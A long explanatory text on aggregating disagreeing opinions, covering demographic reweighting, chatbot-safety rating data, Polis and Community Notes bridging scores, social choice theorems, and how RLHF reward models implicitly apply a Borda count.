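The choice of panel for the ten stakeholders determines whether two of the three statements pass. Suppose the model predicts each group's actual acceptance rate. A passes only if homeowners hold more than half the seats, and C passes only if tenants hold more than about 42%. B passes with any panel, because its predicted support stays between 67% and 71%. Drafters who saw these figures first could pick a panel to get the result they wanted, so they should fix and publish its make-up before making any predictions.

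### Reweighting to a population

Pollsters use a similar two-step method, called multilevel regression and poststratification, but they take the second step's proportions from population figures. The regression estimates opinion for each type of person, and poststratification averages those estimates, weighting each type by its share of the population.

Suppose the ten stakeholders come from a city where 45% of adults are homeowners and 55% are tenants. Support for B in the city is then 0.45 × 71% + 0.55 × 67%, or about 69%. The same sum for the other statements reverses both results:

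| Statement | Homeowners who accept | Tenants who accept | Ten stakeholders | Reweighted to the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 70% | 45% |
| B | 71% | 67% | 70% | 69% |
| C | 14% | 100% | 40% | 61% |

Real surveys use many more types. Two sexes, six age bands, four levels of education, ten districts and two kinds of housing make 960 types, so a survey of 1,000 people has about one person per type. The regression therefore uses partial pooling. It estimates the opinion of young tenants in one district partly from their own answers and partly from those of other tenants, other young people and other residents of the district.

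With few raters, pooling can change the result. A crude version adds one imaginary rater to each group, who accepts A with the overall probability of 70%. Estimated support for A rises from 0% to 17.5% among tenants and falls from 100% to 96% among homeowners. Support in the city becomes 53%, so A now passes, although every tenant who was asked rejected it. If 70 homeowners and 30 tenants had answered the same way, the same adjustment would give 46%, and A would still fail. A real multilevel model uses the data to estimate how strongly to pool, but three tenants provide little data for that estimate.

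Poststratification also requires a count of the people of each type. A census counts tenants but not people who think toxic posts are a problem, so the survey answers that improved Fleisig and colleagues' predictions are hard to use here. Reweighting doesn't correct for differences within a type either. If the tenants who join a consultation are angrier than those who stay at home, giving them more weight makes the result less representative.

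Someone must also decide which population to match. For a rule about one housing estate, that could reasonably be the estate's residents, the whole city or only the people the rule would bind, and each choice would give different weights.

### Ratings of chatbot safety

Most datasets have too few ratings per item to compare types of rater. To allow such comparisons, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had many people judge the same chatbot conversations in *DICES Dataset* and recorded the distribution of answers in each demographic group. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) then fitted Bayesian multilevel models to the ratings in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*. The data covered 252 raters in the United States and India and 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Each conversation had 60 to 104 raters.

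In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully. Of 104 American raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters, so a majority vote among the White raters alone would not have flagged it.

The models gave each rater and each conversation a separate adjustment, so that one strict rater or one shocking conversation would not distort the comparison between groups. With other characteristics held constant, neither race nor gender made a clear difference by itself for most groups, but combinations of the two did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, while the model estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. Opposite effects like these partly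 cancel out when averaged across all women or all Asian raters, so a panel that reserves seats for women could give very different results depending on which women fill them.

Homan and colleagues call these combined effects strong, but they add little to the model as a whole. The model explained about 60% of the variation in ratings with or without them, counting differences between individual raters and conversations. Excluding those differences, it explained 28% without the combined effects and 30% with them. Part of that 30% comes from the phase in which the ratings were collected, not from demographics. Phase accounted for the largest differences between ratings, and the third phase used different conversations from the first two. The combined effects are a reason to check how particular groups respond, but they are a poor basis for guessing what one person thinks.

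Some of the groups were also tiny. Only ten raters were Indigenous, and only seven were in the category "other", which combined four Middle Eastern or North African raters, two who had not given their race and one who had chosen "other". The model gave a 96% probability that raters in this category were less likely than White raters to call a conversation safe. That may well be true of these seven, but they don't form a community whose view anyone could represent.

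The researchers also removed 31 raters as unreliable. They flagged raters partly for disagreeing unusually often with others, but inspected the answers by hand before excluding anyone. Like the reliability models, this kind of check can remove a sincere dissenter.

### Scoring predictions without a single right answer

An accuracy score normally compares each prediction with one correct label. When raters disagree, researchers can instead score the predicted distribution of answers or each rater's predicted answer. The 2025 Learning With Disagreements shared task, a competition in which research teams test their systems on the same datasets, used both methods.

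The two scores can rank models differently. For statement A, a model that predicts 70% acceptance matches the soft label perfectly, even if it can't predict who will reject the statement. If it must give one answer for everybody, its best answer is "accept", which is wrong for three people in ten. A model that predicts that homeowners will accept and tenants will reject is right about all ten. Drafters who want to tell A from B need the second model, because the two statements have the same soft label.

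Researchers often score a predicted distribution with cross-entropy, which takes the logarithm of the probability predicted for each answer, averages the logarithms, weighted by the true shares, and reverses the sign. Lower scores are better. If the true split is 70 to 30, a perfect prediction scores 0.61, a prediction of 50 to 50 scores 0.69 and a prediction of 90 to 10 scores 0.76. Both wrong predictions are off by 20 points, but the second raises the score above 0.61 by almost twice as much. Xu and Jurgens cite work showing that cross-entropy can lack desirable properties such as symmetry and fair penalties, which can hide real differences between models. A simpler measure is the gap in percentage points, which is 20 for both predictions.

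Predictions should also get no credit for matching a rater's slips. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) therefore compare each prediction with the answer that a rater would give most often if asked repeatedly. They estimate the chance f that an answer differs from this one. If a rater answers the same yes-or-no question twice, the two answers differ with probability 2f(1 − f), so if 18% of repeated answers change, f is 10%.

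Suppose that 30% of raters reject a statement and 10% of answers are slips. The corrected share is (0.30 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.20), or 25%. The 25% of raters who mean to reject the statement account for 22.5 percentage points of the rejections, and slips by the other 75% account for the remaining 7.5.

The correction assumes that both sides make mistakes equally often. If only the homeowners make mistakes and the tenants who reject A never do, it removes real dissent. The paper also describes a version for data without repeated questions, which infers mistakes from patterns across raters. According to the paper, this version handles an individual's stable view poorly when it doesn't follow a group pattern.

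The method cut a reported score on a popular toxicity task from 0.95 to 0.73. The score is the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The lower figure is for an ideal classifier that always predicts the majority's label. No model that gives everyone the same answer could close that gap, because the remaining errors come from people who disagree with the majority.

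### How far group membership predicts an answer

According to Xu and Jurgens, research has moved from predicting one consensus label to predicting individuals, then groups, and recently whole distributions. Many newer models represent each rater as a list of numbers instead of giving each rater an output layer, which lets them handle thousands of raters with few labels each. The most successful models use partial pooling.

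Evidence is mixed on whether demographics help predict a rater's answers. The survey cites studies in which adding them brought limited gains, and a 2025 finding that models trained with demographic information seem to learn mainly about particular raters rather than patterns that hold across a group. The results from *Jury Learning* fit this, since information about raters' groups reduced the error by 0.09 and information about the individuals reduced it by a further 0.20.

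Asking a large language model to answer as, for example, a 60-year-old tenant is a shortcut with the same weakness. Xu and Jurgens report that such descriptions explain only a small part of the variation in people's answers, that results change with the wording of the request, and that the method can amplify stereotypes. It also produces less disagreement than real people do, so it is a bad substitute for them when drafters are looking for dissent.

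Demographics are still useful for deciding whom to ask. Drafters should justify the seats on a panel by who is affected, then fill them with people who have given their own answers.

### A predicted answer is not consent

A tenant who accepts a rule has read it and taken a position that others can hold them to, whereas a model predicts acceptance only from the rule's resemblance to others the tenant accepted. The tenant may know something about the new rule that no earlier answer reflects, or may change their mind after hearing a neighbour's objection. Even a perfectly accurate prediction would not give the tenant the chance to refuse, bargain or ask for different wording. AI agents that speak for people in a discussion raise the same problem.

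Defenders of prediction can reply that the usual alternative is to ignore absent people. If no tenant has time to read the fortieth draft of a clause, estimating tenants' reactions is better than assuming they agree. This is a good reason to use predictions to guide the drafters' attention, but not a reason to count them as votes. Fleisig and colleagues take a similar view, and suggest using their model to find texts on which a community should give more ratings or make the decision itself.

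Drafters of a governing document could predict reactions to every new wording, then ask members of each group about the wordings that group would probably reject. They could also show participants the answers predicted for them and let them correct any that are wrong. Direct questions are most needed for groups with few past answers, because predictions about those groups are the least reliable.

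Gordon, Patel and colleagues also warn that a platform could use a simulated panel to avoid blame for its decisions. They want organisations to publish the panel's make-up and let stakeholders challenge it, much as lawyers in American courts can object when the other side removes a juror. The organisation remains responsible for the verdict, since it chose both the panel and the model that predicted the panel's answers.

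## Scores that reward agreement across groups

A group with most of the seats on a simulated panel can still pass a statement that everybody else rejects. Bridging scores prevent this by giving a high score only to statements supported by groups that usually disagree. The two best-known examples are the consultation platform Polis and X's Community Notes. Neither meets May's condition that swapping two people's ballots changes nothing, because the effect of a vote depends on how the voter has voted before.

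### From votes to groups in Polis

The organiser of a Polis consultation writes a prompt and some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also write statements of up to 140 characters for others to vote on. Several governments have used Polis, and the AI developer Anthropic used it to gather public input for an AI constitution.

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the software turns votes into groups:

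1. It builds a rating matrix, with +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. It fills each empty cell with the statement's average vote and leaves out people who cast fewer than seven votes.
2. It reduces each person's row to two coordinates with principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which people's votes differ most. On the resulting map, people who vote alike are close together.
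3. It sorts people into groups with k-means clustering. This method places a number of centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups settle. The software tries between two and five groups and picks the number that separates people most clearly.

Filling empty cells with averages makes people who vote on few statements look more typical than they are. Suppose one of the three tenants in the running example never sees statement A. The other nine votes are seven agrees and two disagrees, so the software fills the gap with their average, +0.56, a mild agreement, although both other tenants disagreed. To correct for this, the software moves people who voted on few statements away from the centre of the map. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the centre as before. Small and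 colleagues call their handling of missing votes "somewhat ad hoc". *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) adds that principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data.

### Group-informed consensus

Once it has the groups, Polis estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with a statement:

(agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

As in the simple score for New York's survey, the extra terms add one imaginary vote each way. Multiplying the results for all the groups gives the statement's group-informed consensus, which Small and colleagues call "group-aware consensus". Polis needs dozens of participants, so the ten stakeholders can only illustrate the formula, with homeowners and tenants as the two groups:

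| Statement | Homeowners | Tenants | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8/9 | 1/5 | 0.18 |
| B | 6/9 | 3/5 | 0.40 |
| C | 2/9 | 4/5 | 0.18 |

B now beats A, although each has seven supporters. A ties with C, which has only four supporters, because each group contributes one number to the product whatever its size. The exact tie comes from the imaginary votes, which have less effect as real votes accumulate. If 100 people voted in the same proportions, A would score 0.03 and C 0.15.

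Drafters can use the score to rank statements, but not to decide whether to adopt them. A statement accepted by three of the seven homeowners and one of the three tenants would score 0.18, the same as A, even though most members of both groups reject it. Scores also fall as the number of groups rises. If 80% of every group agrees, the product is 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five. Drafters should therefore compare scores only within one consultation, and publish each group's level of support next to the scores.

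### Uber in Taiwan

In 2015, the organisers of vTaiwan, a public consultation process, used Polis to discuss how Taiwan should regulate Uber. After they removed unclear, irrelevant and repetitive statements and people who had cast too few votes, 98 statements and 1,238 participants remained. The software sorted the participants into one group in favour of Uber and one against. The groups disagreed about whether Uber was regulated enough, but both wanted drivers to have liability insurance.

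Small changes in wording could turn a divisive statement into a shared one. People in the anti-Uber group tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but they didn't dispute that taxi services could improve. A survey with a fixed list of statements might have included only the divisive version.

The map's two dimensions captured about 28% of the variation in votes, so most of the differences between participants did not affect the grouping.

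### Support that viewpoint doesn't explain

On Community Notes, contributors write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The system has no separate grouping step. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that before 28 February 2022, a note needed "helpful" ratings from at least 84% of its raters. One political side could meet that threshold alone if few people from the other side rated the note.

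The model that replaced this rule, set out in *Birdwatch* (2022) and named after the system's original title, predicts every rating:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

Apart from the overall mean, each term has a counterpart in the item-response models for opinions:

| Community Notes | Item-response model | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rater intercept | Leniency | How readily this person rates notes as helpful |
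| Note intercept | Appeal, d | How helpful people find the note, whatever their viewpoint |
| Rater factor | Position | Where the rater stands on the main line of disagreement |
| Note factor | Discrimination, a | How strongly ratings of the note depend on that position |

The software estimates all these numbers from the ratings, as an item-response model does. But it predicts the rating itself instead of a probability, and it penalises large values where a Bayesian model would use priors. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) gives the penalties as 0.15 for intercepts and 0.03 for factors. The heavier penalty on intercepts favours viewpoint as the explanation for a note's support when general appeal could also explain it.

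X shows a note if its intercept is at least 0.40. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gaming Consensus* that, once the raters' values are known, estimating a note's values amounts to plotting its ratings against the rater factors and fitting a straight line. The line's slope is the note factor, and its height where the rater factor is zero gives the intercept.

Suppose homeowners have a factor of +1 and tenants −1, with no penalties or differences in leniency. In this simple case, the height of each line in the middle is the average of the two groups' acceptance rates. The line for A rises from 0 among tenants to 1 among homeowners, so its height in the middle is 0.50. The height is 0.69 for B and 0.57 for C. The model subtracts the overall mean from all three, which leaves their order unchanged. A hundred more homeowners who accept A would not raise the height of its line in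 the middle.

An average penalizes uneven support less than Polis's product does. Support of 100% in one group and 40% in the other gives the same average as 70% in both, but the product (without imaginary votes) is 0.40 in the first case and 0.49 in the second. To prevent one-sided notes from passing, X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from raters on each side of zero, and the note's own factor must lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

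### How well Community Notes works

Bertani and colleagues cite early evidence that Community Notes can be about as accurate as professional fact-checkers, and that people repost misleading posts less once a note appears. Bridging's contribution to these results is less clear. In the study, ten evaluators judged 80 notes written before the 2022 change and 80 written after it. The later notes scored higher on average for helpfulness (28.8 against 15.5), but the difference was not statistically significant. Bertani and colleagues sometimes call this an improvement, which the test does not support.

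Contributors' estimated positions also became less sharply divided after the change, including among people active both before and after it. But the share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%. The study had no control group, so other changes on the platform may have contributed to both results.

People may have become more open to notes from the other side, or they may have learned to give the ratings that the system rewards. New contributors earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual outcome. According to Andreou and Sirivianos, Alimohammadi and colleagues argue that consensus-based moderation pushes minority raters towards the majority view. Alimohammadi and colleagues would instead weight raters by demonstrated reliability, but on questions of value, someone would again have to decide whose values count as reliable.

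Most notes never appear. Selvam and colleagues report that, of the 1.85 million notes in X's data in January 2025, 7.9% had "helpful" status, 4.0% had "not helpful" status and 88.1% were waiting for more ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had published 10.85% of notes in data from June 2026, but they left out notes with fewer than five ratings, so the higher figure doesn't show that the share rose. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share of notes rated helpful had broadly declined since May 2024.

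Notes that do appear are often late. Bertani and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours after the original post, while reposts have a half-life of about six hours. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) measures the delay from when someone writes the note and reports a mean of 21.7 hours but a median of 6.2, so a minority of very slow notes raises the average. Drafters who revise a document over several months can tolerate such delays, but they would have more trouble with a method that left 88% of their statements undecided.

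Ratings are becoming scarcer relative to notes. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) found that submitted notes grew by 59% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%, which implies that total ratings rose by only about 3%. AI systems now write some of the notes, and *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) uses the same note intercept to measure how helpful contributors find them. If AI makes statements easy to write, consultations could also end up with far more statements than people are willing to rate.

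The shortage affects small language communities most. According to *Community Notes* (2025), 48 languages had fewer than 100 notes each, and 42 of them had no note rated helpful. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 7.76% of Greek-script notes. After adjusting for how few ratings those notes receive, the figure rises to 11.68%, slightly above the global rate. Too few people rated Greek notes, but the bridging rule itself did not seem to disadvantage them.

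### Groups depend on what people saw

Critics can object that bridging protects whatever groups the software happens to find. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) studied 119 Polis consultations and could not reproduce the reported groups from the published votes. The software starts each calculation from the previous result, so the final groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrived. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone and got the reported number in 70 of 112 consultations. Polis also always produces at least two groups, so a report of two groups is weak evidence that the public is divided.

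The scores in the running example also depend on the grouping. B would lose its lead over A if the software split the homeowners by their answers to B. A and B would each score 0.13, and C would score 0.06.

Participants also see only some of the statements. In consultations where participants kept adding statements, the typical participant voted on only 15% of those available. Organisers across the 119 consultations also rejected about 45% of the statements that participants wrote. Polis doesn't show the remaining statements equally often. Under the priority formula it used from 2018 to early 2025 and restored in July 2026, a statement that ten people have all accepted gets 121 times the priority of one that ten people have all rejected, if the two are equally far from the centre of the map. A view that is unpopular at first may therefore get too few votes to reveal the group that holds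 it.

Drafters can avoid much of this by keeping the list of statements short. In consultations where most people could finish, the typical participant voted on 93% of the available statements. Gelauff advises organisers to do their own analysis after voting closes. Drafters can also calculate the score for known groups, such as tenants and homeowners, instead of the groups the software finds.

Community Notes has a related weakness, because its model includes only one dimension of disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted it to 212.9 million ratings and found that adding a second dimension improved its predictions, while a third added little. They interpret the first as left against right and the second as trust in institutions. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters on the first dimension, X published 71.5% of those that divided raters least on the second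 and 11.7% of those that divided them most.

Adding the second line would not by itself get these notes published, because their intercepts are low in both versions of the model, but it would show why they fail. Similarly, if B's three opponents were all carers, a score based only on homeowners and tenants would not show that.

### A veto for small groups

A group's influence on the Polis score doesn't depend much on its size. Suppose the software divides 1,000 participants into a group of 990, who all support a statement, and a group of ten, who all reject it. The statement scores 0.08, although 99% of participants support it. A statement with 60% support in both groups scores 0.35.

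Supporters of bridging can answer that the method is meant to do this. If the ten people would lose their homes, a majority of 990 shouldn't settle the matter. But the formula gives the ten the same power if they merely dislike the wording, because it doesn't measure how much is at stake. The drafters could find out which case applies by asking the ten for their reasons.

Drafters could also soften the veto by raising each group's number to the power of its share of participants before multiplying. With powers of 0.7 for the homeowners and 0.3 for the tenants, B scores 0.65, A 0.57 and C 0.33, so B stays first and A moves ahead of C. Weighting by share is a reasonable compromise when the groups have similar amounts at stake, but equal weights are easier to defend when a rule falls mainly on the smaller group.

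### Bland statements

Every homeowner and tenant could accept the statement "landlords and tenants should treat each other fairly". It would get the example's highest possible score, 0.71, without settling any dispute between them. In Community Notes, too, agreement is easiest where people have little to argue about. In the data Andreou and Sirivianos analysed, X published 27.2% of notes about scams but only 6.7% of notes about immigration.

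Groups can also agree on specific, enforceable rules, such as compulsory liability insurance for Uber drivers. The score doesn't measure how specific a statement is, so drafters should use it to compare statements that answer the same question, such as proposals for 30, 60 or 90 days' notice. They can then ask whether adopting the winning statement would require anyone to act differently.

### Coordinated ratings

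People can also organise to influence the result. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note lost its helpful status about a day later, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the change. The Tow Center found at least twenty other similar appeals by that channel and one other.

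Bridging makes it harder to promote a statement with votes from one side but easier to block one, since one side's opposition can be enough. Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes, also found that coordinated accounts can make a note's support look more diverse than it is.

In response, X added a check called population sample filtering. It recalculates the score using only ratings that X asked contributors to give, and holds a note back if the result differs too much from the full score. X also looks for accounts that rate suspiciously alike and tests whether a note still passes without the most active 0.1% of raters. A public consultation can use a simpler version of the sampling check by inviting a random sample of residents, assigning them statements and reporting their answers separately from volunteers' answers.

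### Shared support and good rules

Agreement between groups that usually disagree is good evidence that a rule isn't just one side's preference, but both sides can still be wrong or unfair to someone else. Homeowners and tenants might both want to keep homeless shelters out of the neighbourhood. The people who need the shelters are in neither group, so their objection would not lower the score.

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue that AI tools for collective decisions should not replace the fair and transparent procedures that people need to reconcile competing interests and values. One project they review had an AI system draft policies from the statements that caused the least disagreement.

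Those procedures matter most when no option has shared support. Suppose C would stop landlords from evicting tenants without a reason. It scores 0.18, and the opposite statement, that landlords should keep this power, would score 0.16 if everyone reversed their vote. Neither has agreement across groups, but if the drafters leave C out, landlords keep the power anyway. On X, a note that fails to win agreement isn't shown, but in a governing document, requiring agreement across groups favours whoever benefits from the current rules. Drafters therefore need to decide what happens when the groups can't agree.

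One possibility is to choose a set of statements in which each group finds some of what it wants, instead of looking for statements that everyone supports. Gelauff cites a randomised trial in which participants felt better represented by a summary produced with a method from social choice theory than by the one from Polis.

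## Choosing a rule when opinions are spread out

A model of disagreement can estimate what people think, for instance that nearly all homeowners and few tenants would accept a draft rule. Drafters still need a decision rule to determine whether to adopt it. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, compares decision rules.

### Six rules for the same opinions

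Suppose a city is writing rules for a housing chatbot and must choose how it answers by default. Under option x, answers are short. Under option y, every answer also explains in detail how to get help with rent and evictions. Option z keeps answers short but adds one line about where to find help. A model estimates what each of seven homeowners and three tenants would gain compared with the current chatbot:

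| Option | Gain per homeowner | Gain per tenant | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| y | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| z | 0.6 | 3 | 13.2 |

In a vote between x and y, x wins by seven to three, although y has more than twice the total gain. Other rules give other results:

| Decision rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | x |
| Highest mean gain | y |
| Best outcome for the worst-off group | z |
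| Two-thirds support in every group | z |
| Proportional share of ten similar decisions | x in seven, y in three |
| Several defaults | x for homeowners, y for tenants |

Better estimates would not settle which rule to use. Suppose the model's estimate of the average tenant's gain from y is 5, with a standard deviation of 2. The total is higher for y than for x whenever that gain exceeds 7/3, which has a probability of about 91%. More data might raise this to 99%, but a homeowner could still argue that seven votes should beat three.

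A majority vote needs the least information, because nobody has to compare one person's gain with another's. Choosing the option with the highest mean takes account of how much is at stake, but it makes sense only if a tenant's 5 is five times a homeowner's 1. Choosing the best outcome for the worst-off group ensures that both groups get something, but it would mean picking z over y even if y were worth 500 to each tenant.

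Multiplying the gains instead of adding them is a compromise that favours even results over uneven ones, as the product in the Polis score does. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes multiplying the gains as more egalitarian than adding them. In the chatbot example, this rule selects z because the products for x and y are zero.

A rule that requires two-thirds support in every group selects z because z is the only option that benefits both groups. In the running example, the same rule adopts only B, which barely passes with two of the three tenants accepting it. Often the rule would select nothing and leave the current rules in place.

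A proportional rule can give each group some of what it wants. If homeowners decide seven of ten similar questions and tenants decide three, each homeowner gains 7 and each tenant gains 15. For the three draft statements, adopting A and C gives each of the ten stakeholders at least one they accept, while adopting A and B leaves one tenant with none.

Offering several defaults would give every user their favourite option, for a total gain of 22. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a group of people who can't agree on a restaurant and split up for dinner. This approach suits a chatbot's style, but a landlord and a tenant who share a lease need a single notice period. It also doesn't work for rules that protect other people from the user, because the users who most need restraining would choose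 the weakest version. Halpern and colleagues add that personalised systems may narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views.

### Arrow's theorem

With three or more options, knowing everyone's exact ranking may still not identify a winner. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters, in which the options can be called P, Q and R:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
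|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R |
| 4 | P, R, Q |
| 9 | Q, R, P |
| 4 | R, P, Q |
| 2 | R, Q, P |

A Borda count gives an option two points for each voter who ranks it first and one point for each who ranks it second. R wins with 25 points, ahead of Q with 24 and P with 20. An instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first-place votes, which is R, and transfers each of those votes to the voter's second choice. P then beats Q by 12 to 11.

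A third method, ranked pairs, compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer P to Q (12 to 11), Q to R (13 to 10) and R to P (15 to 8), so the group's preferences form a circle even though each voter's ranking is consistent. Ranked pairs breaks the circle by ignoring the narrowest majority, P over Q, so Q wins. Each option therefore wins under one of the three rules.

In 1951, Kenneth Arrow proved that this difficulty is general. He looked for a way to turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking that meets these conditions:

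- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It produces a complete and consistent ranking, with no circles.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

Only dictatorships, in which the group's preferences always follow one particular person's, satisfy all four conditions. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the usual response is to weaken the last condition. The Borda count violates it. Under it, R beats Q when all three options are available, but Q beats R by 13 to 10 if the drafters withdraw P, even though nobody has changed their mind about Q or R.

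May's theorem supports majority rule for a single statement, where the only options are to accept or reject it. Arrow's theorem applies only when there are three or more options, as when drafters choose among three wordings of a rule. Approving statements one at a time avoids Arrow's theorem but can produce a document whose parts conflict.

Arrow's theorem is about rankings, which don't measure how strongly anyone feels, so it doesn't show that fair group decisions are impossible. Ranking options by total score can meet all four conditions if scores are comparable between people and don't depend on which other options are available. In practice, scores often do depend on the other options. A tenant might accept 60 days' notice if the alternative is 30, but reject it if 90 is also possible.

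### Strategic answers

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a related result in the 1970s. If a rule picks one winner from three or more options without using chance, lets each option win under some set of votes, and doesn't simply follow one person, then in some situations a voter can get a better result by misreporting their preferences.

In the example with 23 voters, nine people rank Q first, R second and P last. If two of them falsely rank R last, R's Borda score falls from 25 to 23 and Q wins with 24. Even one such voter could force a tie. Conitzer and colleagues note that a vote is harder to manipulate when voters don't know how others will vote, but drafters often can't guarantee that voters won't know.

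A rater who cares about only one statement can't gain by lying in a simple majority vote on it. But lying can help if a rater's answers on one statement affect their influence on others. In a reliability model, a tenant could side with the majority on statements they care less about to gain more weight on the one about evictions. On Polis, people could vote with the other group until the software places them in it.

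Scores are easier to manipulate than votes on single statements. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people scoring a chatbot's answer from 0 to 10. Two give it 6, and the third thinks it deserves 3. By reporting 0, the third person lowers the mean from 5 to 4, which is closer to 3. The median is 6 whether the third person reports 3 or 0. With a median, nobody gains by exaggerating if each person only wants the result to be as close as possible to their own score.

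Exaggerated scores have little effect on the median because it doesn't depend on how far the extreme scores are from the middle. For the same reason, the median doesn't reflect how much is at stake for a minority. In the chatbot example, the median gain from y is 0, whether each tenant gains 5 or 500. Drafters who want strong preferences to count have to accept some risk of exaggeration or find a way to limit it. They could give each rater a fixed number of points to divide among the statements, or ask raters for evidence of how a rule would affect them.

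### The voting rule inside preference learning

AI developers often use a decision rule without choosing one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of a model's answers, and a developer uses their choices to train a reward model that gives every answer a score. The developer then trains the AI model to produce answers with high scores. The usual reward model assumes that

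P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = logistic(score 1 − score 2)

A reward model works like an item-response model but leaves out the rater. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences raters' choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as a rater's income. They prove that when hidden context exists, the learned scores rank answers by Borda count, which is each answer's average chance of beating the others.

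When the scores fit the data as well as possible, each answer's average predicted chance of winning equals its actual win rate. The predicted chance rises with the score, so the highest-scoring answers win most often. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen at random and a reward model free to give each answer any score. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking players in tournaments. New York's wiki survey also ranked ideas by a form of Borda count, since an idea's score was its estimated chance of beating a random alternative.

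Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grants less often. Most users benefit slightly, while low-income students may lose information they need to afford college.

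The city's chatbot has the same problem. If all ten people compare x with y, x wins 70% of the time, and its learned score is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The result would be the same whether y were worth 1 or 50 to each tenant. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average gain from comparisons alone, however many there are. But if hidden differences add the same kind of random variation to every option, the ranking by learned score matches the ranking by average gain.

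The missing information may not be hard to collect. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each person are enough to identify the types of rater and how common each is. With only one comparison per person, an indifferent population looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing views.

A Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over those that divide them, although critics say this rewards blandness. It also gives less weight to extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider this harmful in the Pell Grant example but point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

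Near-duplicates are a more practical problem. Suppose someone adds a slightly worse copy of Q to the 23-voter example, and everyone ranks it just below Q. Q's score rises to 47 and R's only to 35, so Q now wins. In a consultation where participants can submit statements, a group could add such copies to help its favourite win, so drafters should merge near-duplicates before ranking.

Many developers take a majority vote on each comparison before they train the reward model. Halpern and colleagues explain that this apparent data-cleaning step replaces the Borda count with Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. P, Q and R each win one contest, so R's narrow Borda victory becomes a three-way tie.

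Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on comparisons in which some raters judged how helpful answers were and others judged how harmless they were. With one type of estimate, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness, but only 53% for the two sets combined. Developers can use this drop as a sign that raters are applying different standards. They still have to decide whether to rank answers by the middle of each range or by its low end. Ranking by the low end penalises answers that some raters strongly dislike.

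### Making the rule explicit

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose the rule openly. In one of their proposals, several people rank the same answers, and a stated voting rule combines the rankings before the reward model learns from them. In another, a model predicts how each person in a representative population would score an answer, and a stated rule combines the predictions. The second proposal resembles *Jury Learning* and is equally vulnerable to poor predictions.

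Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, treat a finished AI system as a voting rule that takes a request and the stated preferences of stakeholders and produces an answer. Evaluators can then test the system for properties that social choice theorists look for in voting rules. For example, they can leave out one stakeholder's preferences and check whether that person likes the new answer better, which would mean that taking part had hurt them. They can also leave out everyone's preferences. If all the stakeholders like the resulting answer better, the system is using their input badly.

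Such failures can happen even when all raters agree. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model can give the lower score to the answer every rater prefers. The model scores all answers with the same formula, so a change that corrects one comparison may make others wrong.

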